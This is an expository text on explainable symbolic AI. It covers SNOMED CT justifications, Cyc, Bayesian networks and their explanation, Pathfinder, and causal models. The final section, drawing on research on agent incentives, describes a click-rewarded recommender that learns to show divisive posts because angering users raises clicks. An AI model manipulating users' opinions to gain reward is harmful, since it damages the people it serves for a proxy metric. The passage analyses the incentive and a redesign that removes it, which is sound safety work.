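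This comparison shows that the definitions of the two amputations are faulty and should refer to the whole finger and the whole hand. Axioms 3 and 4 are true, and deleting either would also remove the correct conclusion about injuries. The justification contains all four axioms without marking the faulty ones, so someone who knows what an amputation is must choose which to repair.

The workaround was also avoidable, because a slightly richer logic, EL+, can state directly that a part of a part is also part of the whole, and classification still takes polynomial time.

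### Finding the axioms

In the January 2005 release of SNOMED CT, the real error was hidden among 379,704 axioms. The simplest way to find a justification is to remove the axioms one at a time, putting an axiom back only if the conclusion no longer follows without it. The axioms that remain form a justification. This method needs one test per axiom, and on SNOMED CT it had not finished after 24 hours.

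A second method splits the ontology in half. If the conclusion follows from one half alone, the program discards the other half and repeats the process. If the conclusion needs axioms from both halves, the program shrinks each half while keeping the necessary axioms from the other. This method took 26 minutes.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn improved the method by discarding irrelevant axioms first. Their program starts with the name "amputation of finger" and collects every axiom whose left-hand side uses only names it has already reached. It adds the names on the right-hand side of those axioms and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. They proved that the resulting collection contains every justification for every conclusion about the starting concept. For finger amputation, the program extracted 57 axioms in 0.04 seconds. Half a second later, it found a justification with six axioms,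 and a further check showed that there was no other. The six axioms differ somewhat from the simplified version above but show the same mistake.

The method also worked on a sample of 27,477 other conclusions. Finding a justification took about a second on average. Justifications typically had seven axioms, 78% had ten or fewer, and the largest had 36. About a third of the conclusions had more than one justification. To remove such a conclusion, an editor has to break all of its justifications, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the ontology.

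All this helps only when someone notices a wrong conclusion. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) describes two SNOMED CT errors that the reasoner missed and human reviewers found. One was a missing link between a concept and a more general one, and the other was a duplicate concept. A missing axiom may not produce a strange conclusion, so there may be nothing to trace.

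### Can people follow a justification?

A short justification can still be hard to understand. In *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011), Matthew Horridge, Samantha Bail, Bijan Parsia and Ulrike Sattler devised a score that predicts this difficulty from features of the justification's axioms. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard for writing ontologies and is much more expressive than EL. They tested the score by asking OWL users to judge whether a conclusion followed, and the results broadly supported it.

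One of their examples, slightly simplified, has three axioms. Something is R-rated if it has a thriller script or if all its violence levels are high. Everything R-rated is a movie. Anything that has a violence level is a movie. Together, these axioms imply that everything is a movie. Anything with a violence level is a movie by the third axiom. If something has no violence levels, then none of them fails to be high, so the condition that all of them are high is met. That makes it R-rated by the first axiom and a movie by the second.

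Each axiom is readable and the proof is only two steps long, but few people would expect the conclusion. The difficulty is that a statement about "all" of something counts as true when there is nothing for it to apply to. EL cannot express this kind of "all" statement, so SNOMED CT's justifications avoid this problem, although one with 36 axioms is probably still hard to read.

### Cyc

SNOMED CT covers one subject in a weak logic, whereas the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to try to cover common sense in general in a very strong one. Lenat thought expert systems failed because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people fall back on when their expertise runs out. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls encoding the world in logical statements a classic idea, familiar in concept to Aristotle and Leibniz.

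Lenat's team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, then realised that Cyc needed the knowledge those articles left out because every reader already had it. One early test was the passage "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Understanding it requires knowing about death, war and rivalry, and why a man might mourn his enemy. Once Cyc had enough knowledge of this kind, Lenat expected it to learn the rest by reading, and eventually by running experiments. Around 1990 he thought it would reach that point by 1995.

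Gaps in the knowledge base produced odd results. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

Cyc's language, CycL, is a higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties and relations as well as about things. No reasoner for such a logic can be both sound (deriving only what follows from its premises) and complete (deriving everything that follows). Lenat gave up completeness, and to speed Cyc up, his team wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each fast on a narrow type of problem. The reasoners share partial results through a common workspace. The team kept a general reasoner as a fallback, but switched it off in 2010 after finding that the system ran faster without it. Cyc may therefore fail to prove a conclusion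 that follows from its knowledge base.

Cyc marks most of its statements as true by default, so that exceptions can override them. It also divides them into contexts called microtheories, which may contradict one another. For example, "Ronald Reagan is president" is true in a context for 1985 but not in one for 1995. By 2010 there were over 20,000 microtheories arranged in a hierarchy, some of them 50 levels deep. Researchers who worked with a version of Cyc reported that a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a new statement. Anyone who learned CycL could read a single assertion, but only specialists could navigate the whole knowledge base.

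According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), the project took 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and produced 30 million rules. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the work, stayed in business by selling applications. The best-documented application helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the sample query "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is an operation on the sac around the heart). The system was supposed to give its chain of reasoning for each patient it selected. Lenat said later that 95% of the assertions used to answer the clinic's queries were already in Cyc. If so, the general knowledge was reusable, but he published nothing that would let outsiders check the figure.

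Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), arguing that even a long argument from Cyc can be trustworthy because a person can inspect each step and trace the source of each piece of knowledge. They wanted to combine Cyc with large language models, which are better at understanding ordinary text. They acknowledged that people still checked every axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

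Liu concluded that Cyc had failed and that there was no evidence of its general intelligence. In essay passages quoted by the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu argues that every known commercial use of Cyc relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and that its supposed common sense gave it no visible advantage over products from companies such as Oracle and IBM.

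These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Lenat and Marcus are mainly defending Cyc's reasoning, which could be auditable even if the system never learned to read. Liu is judging the project by its original goal, which it clearly missed, since Cyc did not start learning on its own in 1995 or in the decades that followed. It is harder to tell whether Cyc's common sense was useful in the meantime, because Cycorp published so little, a serious failing for a system whose main selling point was that people could inspect it. Marcus himself complained in 2015, in a piece with Ernest Davis, that no systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents or abilities had appeared.

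### A proposal to try again in the open

In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) propose an open-source successor to Cyc that anyone could inspect and a nonprofit foundation would run. The paper came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, and several of its co-authors had worked on Cyc. They say restrictive licensing kept Cyc from wider use, and note that OpenCyc, the free version, contained only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

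They plan to share knowledge the way developers share machine-learning models on Hugging Face, rather than build another single, enormous knowledge base. Contributors would publish modules of knowledge, each with its sources and the context in which it applies, and a programmer could install one with a single command. The modules could use different formalisms, including logic programs, probabilistic models and even unambiguous English. This avoids a long argument over the best language, but they acknowledge that there is no easy way to translate knowledge from one formalism to another, so modules from different contributors may not work together.

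The case for the resource is strongest where the rules already exist and mistakes are costly, as in calculating income tax. It is weaker for common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues concede that many of Cyc's original uses, including translation and language understanding, have seen great progress, much of it through neural networks. They also cite programs that do well on the Winograd schema challenge without any explicit store of common sense. In this test, a program must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where the answer seems to require everyday knowledge. In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked such knowledge, and Chaudhri and colleagues regard the question as still open.

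An open licence would let outsiders test the knowledge, which they could hardly do with Cyc, but it would not reduce the work of writing or checking it. The proposal is for language models to draft much of it and for people to review the results. Reviewers would then face the same difficulty as SNOMED CT's editors did with finger amputations, where every axiom looked reasonable until someone noticed what the axioms implied together.

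## Bayesian networks and the explanation of uncertain conclusions

Under the default rule that a wet pavement normally means rain, a reasoner can conclude that it rained and withdraw that conclusion on learning that the sprinkler was on. But the rule doesn't indicate how likely rain still is. MYCIN's certainty factors provided a number, though Adams showed that they could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Bayesian networks compute such numbers using the laws of probability. Someone who understands every arrow and number in a network may still not see why it reached a particular conclusion, although Bayesian networks have a reputation for being interpretable because their graphs are easy to read.

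### Four variables and nine numbers

A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables with arrows between them, in which no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Each arrow runs from a parent to a child. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The graph and tables may come from an expert, from data or, more recently, from a language model. A standard teaching example, adapted from Pearl, is a pavement beside a garden:

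| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Season is wet | none | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler is on | season | 0.6 if dry, 0.1 if wet |
| Rain | season | 0.1 if dry, 0.6 if wet |
| Pavement is wet | sprinkler, rain | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with either one, 0 with neither |

The laws of probability always allow one to write the probability of a complete situation as a product in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones:

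P(season, sprinkler, rain, pavement) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season, sprinkler) × P(pavement | season, sprinkler, rain)

The graph shortens this. Rain has no arrow from the sprinkler, so the third factor becomes P(rain | season). The pavement has no arrow from the season, so the fourth becomes P(pavement | sprinkler, rain). In general,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

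The pavement network needs nine numbers, while a full table of probabilities would need 15. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, but if none of them has more than three parents, the network needs at most 240 numbers.

A Bayesian network requires fewer probabilities than a full joint distribution because it leaves out arrows between some variables. Each missing arrow is an assumption that two variables do not directly depend on each other. If a sprinkler has a sensor that turns it off in the rain, there should be an arrow between rain and sprinkler. Without it, the network will produce wrong probabilities even though its arithmetic is correct.

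### Reading independence from the graph

The season affects the pavement only through the sprinkler and the rain. Someone who already knows whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran learns nothing more about the pavement from the season. This pattern, in which one variable influences another through a third, is called a chain.

The season is also a common cause of the sprinkler running and of rain, a pattern called a fork. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should lower the probability of rain from 0.35 to 0.17, because the season is probably dry. But for someone who already knows the season, seeing the sprinkler running doesn't change the probability of rain.

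The arrows from sprinkler and rain meet at the pavement, which makes it a collider, and observing a collider makes its causes dependent instead of independent. In the wet season, sprinkler and rain are independent until the pavement is found to be wet, after which each is evidence against the other.

These patterns combine into a general test called d-separation. A known variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path through it. A collider blocks the path unless its value is known, or the value of a variable reachable from it by following the arrows. If every path between two variables is blocked, the two are independent given the known variables, whatever numbers are in the tables.

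A missing connection in the graph guarantees that two variables are independent, but connected variables can also be independent. With the numbers above, the pavement is wet with probability 0.5814 in either season, because the extra rain in the wet season exactly makes up for the idle sprinkler. Whether the pavement is wet is therefore independent of the season, although two chains connect them.

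### Explaining away

Suppose it is the wet season, so the probability of rain is 0.60. The pavement can get wet in three ways:

- sprinkler and rain: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.0594
- rain only: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486
- sprinkler only: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036

These add up to 0.5814. If the pavement is wet, the probability of rain is (0.0594 + 0.486) / 0.5814, or 0.94. If the sprinkler is also on, only the first and last cases remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.0594 / (0.0594 + 0.036), or 0.62.

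This is called explaining away. The sprinkler accounts for the wet pavement so well that rain is hardly more likely than it was before anyone saw the pavement. In the earlier hospital example, recent surgery accounted for the fever in the same way. A rule that links "wet pavement" to "rain" with a fixed strength cannot represent this, because the strength of the evidence depends on what else is known.

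Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Individuals vs. BARD* that people had difficulty readjusting their probabilities when psychologists on the team tested them with a problem of this form.

All these calculations apply to observations. Turning the sprinkler on by hand would be an intervention, which provides no evidence about the season and needs a different calculation.

### Inference and its cost

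If the season is unknown, computing the probability of rain given a wet pavement means summing over both seasons and both states of the sprinkler. Adding up every combination is easy here but impractical with 50 variables. Variable elimination saves work by removing one variable at a time and storing the partial results.

In the example, the program can start by removing the sprinkler. For each season and each state of the rain, it computes the probability of a wet pavement, averaged over the sprinkler. In the dry season with rain, for instance, this is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.954. The other three entries are 0.54 (dry season, no rain), 0.909 (wet season, rain) and 0.09 (wet season, no rain). It then removes the season:

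- rain: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.954 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.909 = 0.3204
- no rain: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.261

The probability of rain is 0.3204 / (0.3204 + 0.261), or 0.55.

The amount of computation depends on the largest table the program has to store, which depends on the order in which it removes the variables. To find the size of this table from the graph, one ignores the direction of the arrows and links any two parents of the same child. Removing a variable then links all its remaining neighbours to one another. The width of an order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any order. The pavement network has a treewidth of 2. For yes-or-no variables, each extra unit of treewidth roughly doubles the computation. A network whose links form a tree has a treewidth of 1, so inference is fast even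 with thousands of variables, whereas a 30-by-30 grid needs tables with at least a billion entries.

No exact inference algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give us fast methods for thousands of other problems where none is known. A logical formula can be turned into a network in which each variable of the formula is set by a fair coin flip and a final variable is true exactly when the formula is. The final variable has a nonzero probability of being true only if some combination of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a classic hard problem.

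Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is hard too. Suppose a program could always estimate a conditional probability with an error below 0.5. One could enter as evidence that the formula is true and use the program to estimate the probability that the first coin shows heads. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so heads is compatible with the formula; otherwise, tails is. Fixing that coin and doing the same for each remaining coin would produce a combination that makes the formula true, if there is one.

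Both results concern the worst case. Random simulation works well when the evidence is common, such as a wet pavement, but fails when almost no simulated case matches the evidence. As with the description logic EL, a modeller can make inference fast by limiting what the model can express, here by keeping the treewidth low.

### Ten causes without 1,024 numbers

A yes-or-no effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, and no expert can supply them all. A noisy-OR table assumes that each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and that the effect is absent only if all of them fail independently:

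P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A noisy-OR with ten causes takes ten numbers, or eleven with one for causes that are not in the model. The pavement table is a noisy-OR. Sprinkler and rain each fail to wet the pavement with probability 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.01, and the pavement is wet with probability 0.99 when both are present. The noisy-OR assumes that causes act independently, which is wrong when they interact, as a poison and its antidote do.

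For two causes, this formula is the same as the one MYCIN used to combine certainty factors, a + b(1 − a). But MYCIN used it to reason from evidence to a hypothesis, where nothing corresponds to causes that fail independently. Work on an expert system for pathologists tested how much that matters.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from what they saw under a microscope. The computer scientist David Heckerman and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani began it with colleagues in the early 1980s. It covered over 60 diseases and more than 100 visible features. Heckerman's book *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) cites studies in which nonspecialists disagreed with experts in as many as half of these diagnoses.

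The team first used a scoring method inspired by the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability. One day they replaced it with Bayes' theorem without telling Nathwani, who was running cases through the program. He exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, tells this story and then tests the methods properly. All three used the same probabilities from the expert:

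- Simple Bayes assumes that, for a patient with a given disease, the features are independent of one another.
- The odds-likelihood method, a close relative of certainty factors, assumes that they are also independent among patients without the disease.
- The Dempster–Shafer method takes the probability of the disease given each feature alone and combines these numbers by MYCIN's formula.

The third method is flawed because irrelevant features raise a disease's score. If a disease has a probability of 0.1 and there are ten irrelevant features, each contributes 0.1, and together they raise the score to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Rescaling the scores to add up to one still leaves the scores of rare diseases too high relative to those of common ones.

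Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood each chose the diagnosis implied by the expert's own judgment in 17 of 24 usable cases, and the Dempster–Shafer method did so in 12. Heckerman calculated that a patient diagnosed by the worst method instead of simple Bayes would in effect accept an extra 1-in-100 risk of death. For this system, the results refute the view, held by many AI researchers at the time, that the choice of method hardly affected large systems. They do little to separate simple Bayes from odds-likelihood, a relative of certainty factors. The expert rated simple Bayes higher, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

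Simple Bayes wrongly assumes that findings are independent of one another once the disease is known. In some diseases, for instance, abundant follicles (clusters of immune cells) make damage to the channels between them much more likely. Pathfinder, which used simple Bayes, worked well anyway, and Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that its success led the team to start a company. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, then compared it with a full Bayesian network that included such dependencies.

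| | Simple Bayes | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Approximate hours to build | 48 | 85 |
| Expert's average rating, 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Agreement with the expert's diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss to the patient, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The loss accounts for how harmful each wrong diagnosis would be. The loss differs so much because a few errors were very serious, which also makes it an uncertain estimate. The ratings are stronger evidence that the network was better.

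The network did clearly better in 12 cases. Dependencies between features contributed in eight of these, but in only three had the pathologist observed features that depended on each other. In the other five, the network had helped the expert give better probabilities. For example, he could estimate the probabilities of a cell's colour separately for each type of cell, instead of directly for each disease.

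Nathwani supplied the probabilities, rated the results without knowing which version had produced them, set the standard for a correct diagnosis and judged how bad each error would be. The study therefore shows that the network reproduced his judgment, not that it found the right disease. The two researchers chose this design because, in a separate study that used the true disease as the standard, a nonspecialist's mistakes in reading the slides completely hid the difference between the two versions. That result makes their choice sensible for comparing methods of inference, but it also suggests that pathologists in ordinary hospitals would have gained more from help in recognising features than from a better network.

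### Why a readable graph is not an explanation

The finished Pathfinder network contained 74,854 probabilities, most of them calculated from others, which was too many for anyone to follow a diagnosis through. But even the pavement network, which is small enough to memorise, can produce puzzling conclusions.

Suppose again that the season is unknown. The probability of rain starts at 0.35, rises to 0.55 when we observe that the pavement is wet, and falls to 0.19 when we also observe that the sprinkler is on. The second observation lowers the probability for two reasons: the sprinkler accounts for the wet pavement, and it suggests that the season is dry. The graph shows both paths but not how much each contributes.

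It is not clear how much the wet pavement matters, because its effect depends on the order in which the evidence is seen. If someone sees the pavement first, it raises their probability of rain by 20 percentage points. If they see the sprinkler first, the probability falls from 0.35 to 0.17, and the wet pavement then adds just over one point. Both calculations are correct and end at 0.19.

*A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) distinguishes explanations of the model, of the evidence and of the reasoning. A graph with well-named variables explains the model, but explaining the evidence and the reasoning requires additional methods.

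### Stories, rankings and arguments

One way to explain evidence is to find the situation that best accounts for it. *BayesL* (2025), a language for querying Bayesian networks, distinguishes the most probable explanation, which assigns a value to every variable, from a MAP query, which assigns values only to the variables of interest. If the pavement is wet, two complete situations each have a probability of 42%: a dry season with the sprinkler on and no rain, and a wet season with rain and the sprinkler off. A program that reports only one of them therefore gives a coherent explanation that is probably false.

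The most probable story can also conflict with the most probable answer to a question about a single variable. If the probability of rain in the wet season were 0.59 instead of 0.60, the dry-season story, which has no rain, would be the most probable, yet the probability of rain would still be 55%. In a large network, even the most probable complete story may have a tiny probability.

Other methods rank the evidence by how much each finding changes the conclusion. The resulting short list suits a busy doctor, but the ranking depends on the comparison used, as in the pavement and sprinkler example. Removing one finding at a time does not solve the problem, because if two tests give the same information, removing either one changes nothing and both look irrelevant.

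*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a program intended to describe a network's reasoning. The program finds the paths from the evidence to the variable of interest and calculates how each step changes the probabilities. It ranks the resulting arguments by their effect on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a conclusion is true to the probability that it is false. It then turns the strongest arguments into text, using words such as "strongly", "moderately" and "weakly" to indicate the size of each effect.

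In the main example, a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. The program's explanation is that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely and that, since tuberculosis is absent, lung cancer becomes much more likely.

The difficult part is deciding which paths to combine into one argument. Suppose a light goes on only if two switches are both on. An explanation that treats each switch as a separate argument does not show that both are needed. The program therefore checks whether the separate effects of two arguments, multiplied together, come close to their joint effect. If not, it presents them as one argument.

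These explanations are only approximate. Sevilla and colleagues describe their measure of a step's effect as a heuristic without a clear meaning in probability theory. On seven networks, the probabilities implied by the arguments differed from those of a standard algorithm by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, though they ranked cases in nearly the same order. The arguments also tended to overstate the effect of the evidence. In Lipton's terms, the arguments are post-hoc explanations, even though the underlying model is explicit.

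The method also scales poorly. Sevilla's first paper on it, *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021), left networks of more than 100 variables for future work. The later version is still practical only up to about 20 variables and a treewidth of 2, because the number of paths grows so fast.

Exact methods can also explain a network's decision, such as its choice of diagnosis. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026), for example, looks for conditions that the patient meets and that guarantee the decision.

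### Do people reason better with explanations?

Most studies ask people whether they like an explanation. Sevilla and colleagues showed their explanation to 25 people who worked in computing or engineering and analysed 21 of the responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated it 4.1 for helping them understand how the probabilities changed, compared with 3.24 for a plain statement of the change and 3.15 for an earlier method that sorts the evidence into supporting and non-supporting findings.

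In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) tested the same method on 124 people with little experience of Bayesian networks. Participants saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most said the explanation was clear and increased their trust. But the researchers analysed only 88 responses, mainly because they excluded people who got more than one of five introductory questions wrong, so the result applies to people who had grasped the basics. Because everyone saw the explanation second, participants may also have preferred it partly because they had longer to think about the case.

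The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. In one case, the probability of severe damage rose from 12.8% to 55.3%, but the text described the effect of one of the two arguments as weak. Some participants could not reconcile the words with the numbers on the graph. Others asked where the initial probabilities came from, which no account of the reasoning can show.

The ten hospital doctors in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) were less enthusiastic. They assessed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted, and rated the explanation from a Bayesian network the least understandable and least useful of three. They preferred SHAP, a method that lists how much each input contributed to a black-box model's prediction. The study was small and the doctors had only a short training video, but its results suggest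 that users may not find an explicit model clearer.

The same doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Their approval was therefore no sign that they could spot a mistake. Many of the wrong predictions may have been for borderline cases, and because the doctors saw all three explanations before answering, it is unclear from the study which explanation, if any, misled them.

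Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, gave 240 people either a direct explanation of a causal graph or a story containing the same facts, then measured how accurately they answered questions. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Another analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.89, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. The story helped most clearly when people had to decide which variables to adjust for in estimating a total effect. Both groups received an explanation, so the experiment does not show how either format compares with the graph alone.

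There is stronger evidence that people reason better when they build a network themselves. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gave 59 people three difficult problems about uncertain evidence. Those who built networks with a software tool earned 48% of the available marks on the explicit questions, compared with 20% for those who had only general advice on probability and a blank document. The network builders also had two more hours of training than the other group (3.5 hours compared with 1.5), which may account for some of the difference.

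In the larger experiment by Korb and colleagues, 25 teams using a collaborative version of the tool did far better than 58 people working alone with ordinary office software. This design cannot separate the benefit of the networks from that of teamwork.

Similarly, Pathfinder's expert gave better probabilities once the network broke his judgments into smaller ones. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which prevents mistakes in combining numbers but depends on people to enter the right ones. Their test problems supplied the correct probabilities, so participants did not have to check whether the numbers matched the world.

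## Causal models and the effects of intervening

A Bayesian network can have every probability right and still be a bad guide to what to do. In the pavement network, seeing the sprinkler on lowers the probability of rain from 0.35 to 0.17, because it suggests the dry season. Turning the sprinkler on by hand would not make rain less likely, but the probabilities alone are not enough to show this. One also has to know that the season normally controls the sprinkler, and that a person who turns it on by hand overrides the season.

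A causal graph is a Bayesian network in which each arrow also means that the parent directly influences the child. It can predict the effects of interventions, provided the arrows point from cause to effect.

### Seeing and doing

Pearl writes an intervention as do(sprinkler = on). In the definition that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use in *Agent Incentives*, an intervention replaces the function that normally sets a variable with a constant and leaves all the other functions alone. In the pavement network, this removes the sprinkler's own factor from the product:

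P(season, rain, pavement | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(pavement | sprinkler on, rain)

The two seasons remain equally likely, so the probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. For someone who only sees the sprinkler on, the dry season has a probability of 6/7, and the probability of rain is 6/7 × 0.1 + 1/7 × 0.6 = 0.17.

Lipton's pneumonia example depends on the same distinction, because the low risk the model predicted for patients with asthma held only under the treatment they were already receiving.

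### Estimating an effect without an experiment

Suppose a gardener has years of records and wants to know how much the sprinkler wets the pavement. The records show a wet pavement on 91.5% of days with the sprinkler on and 40.2% of days with it off, a difference of 51 percentage points. This understates the effect, because the sprinkler runs mostly in the dry season, when there is little rain to help it. The fair comparison is within each season:

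| | Pavement wet, dry season | Pavement wet, wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 90.9% | 95.4% |
| Sprinkler off | 9% | 54% |

The adjustment formula averages these figures using how common each season is overall, instead of how common it is among days with the sprinkler on or off:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values z

Here x is the state of the sprinkler, y is whether the pavement is wet, and z is the season. The resulting probability of a wet pavement is 93.2% with the sprinkler on and 31.5% with it off, so the effect is about 62 percentage points.

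The graph determines which variables can serve as z. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that z include nothing that x influences and that it block every path between x and y that starts with an arrow into x. The only such path here runs from the sprinkler back to the season, then through rain to the pavement. Either the season or rain blocks this path, so if the season wasn't recorded, adjusting for rain gives the same answer.

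Adjusting for too much can also cause errors. The sprinkler has no effect on rain, and adjusting for the season correctly gives an estimated effect of zero. But if the gardener also restricts the data to days when the pavement is wet, explaining away makes the sprinkler seem to prevent rain.

### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual question concerns a particular case. The sprinkler was on this morning and the pavement was wet. Would it have been wet if the sprinkler had been off? Answering this requires a structural causal model, which puts all the randomness into background variables and connects everything else by fixed functions. In the pavement network, one background variable could determine whether the rain, if any, is enough to wet the pavement by itself. The calculation has three steps:

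1. Use the evidence to update the background variables. Given what happened this morning, the probability that it rained enough to wet the pavement is 0.17.
2. Set the sprinkler to off, keeping everything inferred about this morning.
3. Compute the result. Without the sprinkler, only the rain could have wetted the pavement, so the answer is 0.17.

The probability of a wet pavement is 0.40 on days when the sprinkler happens to be off, but 0.315 if someone turns it off on a day chosen at random.

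A correct graph and correct probabilities are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients recover and half die, whether or not they take a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial results would be the same in both cases. But would a patient who died after taking the drug have survived without it? The answer is no in the first case and yes in the second. No patient can both take the drug and not take it, so the answer depends on an assumption about how the drug works.

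### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Adjustment requires a graph, and data alone often cannot determine which one. In the pavement network, one alternative graph reverses the arrow between season and sprinkler, so that the sprinkler influences the season, and another reverses only the arrow between season and rain. With suitable tables, both alternatives give exactly the same probabilities as the original, so no amount of observational data can distinguish the three graphs. But if the sprinkler did influence the season, turning it on would make the dry season more likely and lower the probability of rain to 0.17.

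Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose parents are not linked. The pavement is such a collider, so we can learn from data that the arrows from sprinkler and rain point towards it.

Even this requires that there are no unrecorded common causes and that no two effects cancel exactly. The pavement network breaks the second condition because the season's two effects on the pavement cancel. A common search method would treat the resulting independence as evidence that a wet pavement causes rain, and would then find other evidence for the opposite direction. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation looks the same in a small data set.

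Stronger assumptions can settle the direction of some causal links. An effect cannot come before its cause, so dates can rule out one direction. The form of the relationship can also reveal direction. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed that if there are no hidden common causes, every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, and the noise does not follow a bell curve, then data can identify the whole graph.

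The most reliable way to tell the three graphs apart is to experiment. If the gardener used a coin toss to decide when to run the sprinkler, and the season changed with the result, the sprinkler must influence the season. But this experiment could not show whether the season influences rain or the reverse. Setting the season would distinguish all three graphs, but nobody can do that.

### What an agent has an incentive to influence

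Causal graphs can also describe a system that makes choices. A causal influence diagram adds decision nodes, which an agent controls, and utility nodes, which represent what the agent tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

One example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also change the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

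- posts → clicks
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- original opinions → later opinions
- original opinions → model of the user → posts

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by using its decision to influence that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a utility. Here, one such path runs from the posts through the later opinions. No path leads from the posts to the original opinions, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them, although it would gain from controlling them if it could.

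Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose neutral posts leave users calm and divisive posts make them angry, with these click rates:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 30% | 30% |
| Divisive posts | 20% | 50% |

The system will choose divisive posts, which get 50%, over neutral ones, which get 30%. If posts could not change the user's mood, divisive posts would get only 20% and the system would choose neutral ones, so it chooses divisive posts only because they make people angry.

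Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The causal graph then has no path from the posts through the user's later opinions to the reward, and the system in the example would choose neutral posts. The prediction must be about the original user, because training the model on clicks from people already angered by earlier posts would bring the problem back. The redesigned system could still change people's opinions by accident, since the redesign removes only the incentive to do so.

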